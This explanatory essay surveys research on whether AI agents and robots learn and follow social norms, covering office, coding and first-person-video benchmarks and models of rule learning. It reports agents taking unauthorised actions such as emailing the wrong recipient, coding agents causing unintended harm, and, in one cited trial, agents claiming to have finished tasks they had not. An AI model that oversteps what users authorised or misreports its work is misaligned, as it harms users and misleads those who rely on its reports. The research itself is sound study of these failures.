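In HazardArena, robots trained only on safe tasks carried out the hazardous versions almost as often as the safe ones. Office agents also do harmful things while pursuing a legitimate goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each containing a trap such as two similar recipients or a change that affects other records. Software checked whether the agent had met the goal and whether the user had authorised every action.

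Agents took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous tasks and 8.4% for the rest. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, so a test that measured only completion would have counted them as successes. Agents caused about twice as much damage in tasks that involved several tools or interdependent records as in tasks with independent records.

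Coding agents did worse on *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a collection of harmless programming tasks that an agent can complete in a harmful way. Leading agents solved over 95.1% of the tasks on average but only 37.0% safely, so about three in five successful runs caused some unintended harm. The two benchmarks use different tasks and definitions of harm, so the difference in their results doesn't show that coding is riskier than office work.

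The comparison with HazardArena is loose. HazardArena controlled the robots' training data, whereas these studies tested finished models whose training may have included many warnings about deleted files. In both the robots and the agents, skill at a task does not bring restraint with it.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

When Zhao and colleagues told their three models the exact rule, the models still broke it in 36.2% of trials. They failed to recognise the norm in 12.5% of trials, down from 47.3%, but sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other in 21.9%, up from 6.8%. Similarly, a robot might know to present a knife handle first but still hand it over blade first because turning it is awkward, or fail to deliver it at all.

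*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a model acts on its own judgement, which is not quite the same as following a rule from its instructions. The model first judges an action as an observer. It then faces the same situation as an agent, and the researchers log its choice. The model contradicts itself if it does what it had called wrong.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire about values with their choices in realistic scenarios. The models agreed closely with one another on the questionnaire, with correlations of 0.85 to 1.0, but their stated values matched their choices only weakly. People in the study showed the same gap. Developers therefore can't certify an agent by asking about its values.

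An agent's account of its own work can be unreliable too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory trial in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat and control of a computer. In several cases the agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, which people rarely think to tell an assistant not to do.

### Judging norms from first-person video

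Models still judge physical situations unreliably, which limits how far an agent can act on its own judgement. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on what the person wearing a camera should do next. Its 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos cover seven kinds of norm: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. Many questions involve a conflict between norms. For instance, when a hiking companion is stuck in mud, the best choice is to get to dry ground first instead of stepping straight in to help.

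The best model chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Rezaei and colleagues report a top score of 58% on a set of 200 verified questions. More than 70% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene. Models did fairly well on safety and coordination but struggled with communication, which includes making one's movements easy for others to interpret.

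*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores for 543 of these questions, all from videos with another person present. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the best model in the original study when scored on choosing the action alone. It is unclear how much models have improved, because the newer selection or the way of testing was probably easier: GPT-4o scored 56.7% on it and 45.1% on the full benchmark.

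Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that action 51.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4%. When the replacement came from an unrelated video, its accuracy fell only to 62.6%, so the extra option was not the main cause of the larger drop.

Copying others is sometimes right, so the researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 questions about scenes with roles only one person can fill. A model looking out from behind home plate at a baseball game should act as the umpire, but some models chose to bat. GPT-5.4 answered 66.1% correctly, while a person who tried 200 of the questions got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or wait, but 50.9% when it was to do something. The researchers also trained five models further on an existing set of first-person data. This made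 all five worse, and their average score fell from 29.9% to 18.2%.

This gives developers reason to doubt that first-person video will teach robots manners. Each handover has a giver and a receiver, and a robot that confused the two might hold out an empty gripper when it should be offering a cup. However, the models were answering questions rather than controlling robots, and a robot's own training may teach it to distinguish the roles.

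### Why pointless rules are informative

Agents, like robots, have to tell norms from mere regularities. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates the two by asking models whether reporting someone's wrongdoing is right, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. Watching behaviour mainly shows what people do, and their reactions to a breach help to show what is right.

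*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the wood, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that inferred the purpose of an arrow from watching them might sensibly leave out the smoking and use any feathers. But the other men mock the one man who uses bright feathers and leave him out of village life, which shows that using dark feathers is a rule.

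Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such rules silly, meaning that breaking one does no direct material harm to anyone. They argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its important ones. In their simulation, 100 agents repeatedly decide whether to stay in a group. Staying pays only if more than half of the others punish violations. An agent estimates that share as

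$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count the punishers and non-punishers it has seen, added to its starting beliefs. An established member with $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$ puts the share at 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher barely changes that. A member whose confidence has been shaken might start with 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate is again 60%, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and the agent may leave a group that is working well.

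Silly rules give agents more chances to observe one another between the encounters that matter. When nine out of ten encounters involved a silly rule that was easy to enforce, about three quarters of the shaken groups survived the simulation. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more of their members. When punishers really were a minority, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But if enforcement was burdensome, silly rules drove members away.

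The simulated agents already knew every rule and had to learn only whether others enforced them. The claim that an outsider could learn the rules themselves more easily is an extension of the argument, but it is plausible for a household robot. If someone objects when the robot offers a butter knife blade first, the robot learns at almost no risk that this household cares how people hand over knives. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and reports that pointless rules help them learn to enforce and comply.

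An agent must still distinguish silly rules from important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if it treats every enforced rule as equally important, it will compromise on important rules as much as on silly ones when it can't follow them all.

### Learning rules that a group shares

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that assumes everyone around it is following the same rules while pursuing their own interests. It can then combine evidence from different people instead of learning each person's habits separately. For each possible rule $\nu$, it updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

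$$P(\nu \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

The learner finds the probability of other agents' actions under a rule by working out what those agents would do if they were obeying it. So if an agent walks past apples it would like to eat, that is evidence for a rule against taking them.

The learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules in a simulated orchard about picking apples, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. It considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps it had identified 83% of the real ones, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones.

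Some of the false rules nearly duplicated real ones, and others described things that never happened. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the learner inferred that doing so was forbidden. It also had low confidence in a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. In a kitchen, a robot could similarly mistake an accident of the layout for a rule and treat a real rule as optional because people find it hard to keep.

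### What a complaint reveals

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments but note that it would provide evidence of a norm as well as a motive to follow it. Suppose a new office agent sees that everyone copies the team leader into emails to clients, and thinks this is equally likely to be a norm or only a habit. If people would do it 95% of the time in either case, reading more of these emails won't help the agent decide which it is.

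Then someone leaves the team leader out. Suppose colleagues object to 40% of such omissions if there is a norm and to 2% if there isn't. An objection is 20 times as likely under a norm, so one objection raises the probability of a norm from 50% to 95%. If nobody objects, the probability falls only to 38%, because people let many breaches pass.

An agent has to know how often people see a breach and don't object. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predict more intervention than people report, and that they fail to capture how the decision to object depends on who is present and who feels entitled to speak. An agent that expected objections to 90% of breaches would treat the same silence as strong evidence against a norm, and lower its estimate of the probability that one exists to 9%.

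Complaints can also be hard to recognise. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion without saying which rule someone broke. In their experiment, modules that took refusals into account copied fewer quirks than the others but still copied some.

Recordings of smooth handovers contain few such reactions, so a developer who keeps only the best recordings discards most of the reactions. One clip in which the receiver flinches, or turns the knife around before using it, may reveal more about the convention than a hundred clips in which nothing goes wrong. A software agent gets equivalent feedback when a colleague reverses its change or asks it not to do something again. But people complain only about what they notice. The Awá noticed bright feathers at once, but a client may never find out that an agent sent their private file to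 a stranger.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Software agents can read why a rule exists, which a robot trained on recordings cannot do. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles, which may no longer apply once the emergency is over. An agent can work this out if it understands the rule's purpose, but not if it has only watched drivers avoid the road. Office systems also keep a history of who changed what and why, which gives an agent far better clues than an unbroken vase gave Shah and colleagues' robot.

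Unlike the robots, language models are also trained on people's judgements of good and bad answers, so their training includes disapproval as well as examples to copy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes another method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Recent versions rely more on judgement than on fixed rules, which should help in unfamiliar situations.

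These advantages largely resolve the worry about blind copying for norms that people have written down or that hold almost everywhere. Wynn and colleagues chose made-up rules so that their models could not rely on prior knowledge. Their result still applies to the unwritten customs of a particular team or household, which general training cannot include.

Agents can also ask questions, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test did not allow. Asking should help most with ambiguous requests, where agents did the most damage. But an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it can ask about it. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models interviewed simulated users about the software those users wanted. The models uncovered a fair share of the unstated requirements about functions and content, but almost always less than 1% of those about visual style. A robot that asked people how they wanted to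 receive a knife might likewise never ask who else was in the kitchen.

Unlike a cut, many mistakes in software can be undone. An agent can restore an earlier version of a document or delete a mistaken calendar entry, but it can't take back an email that someone has read or recover a file that had no backup. An agent that can tell these cases apart could act freely when a mistake would be reversible and ask first when it wouldn't, which would save users from constant questions.

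Despite these differences, models trained in each of the ways described here show a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it. Developers therefore need to test what an agent does, and to score its side effects separately from its success. This is easier with software than with robots, because a developer can copy an entire office system, let an agent delete the wrong files in the copy a thousand times, and train it on the results without harming anyone. Someone still has to decide which changes count as damage, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* did for each of its 201 tasks.
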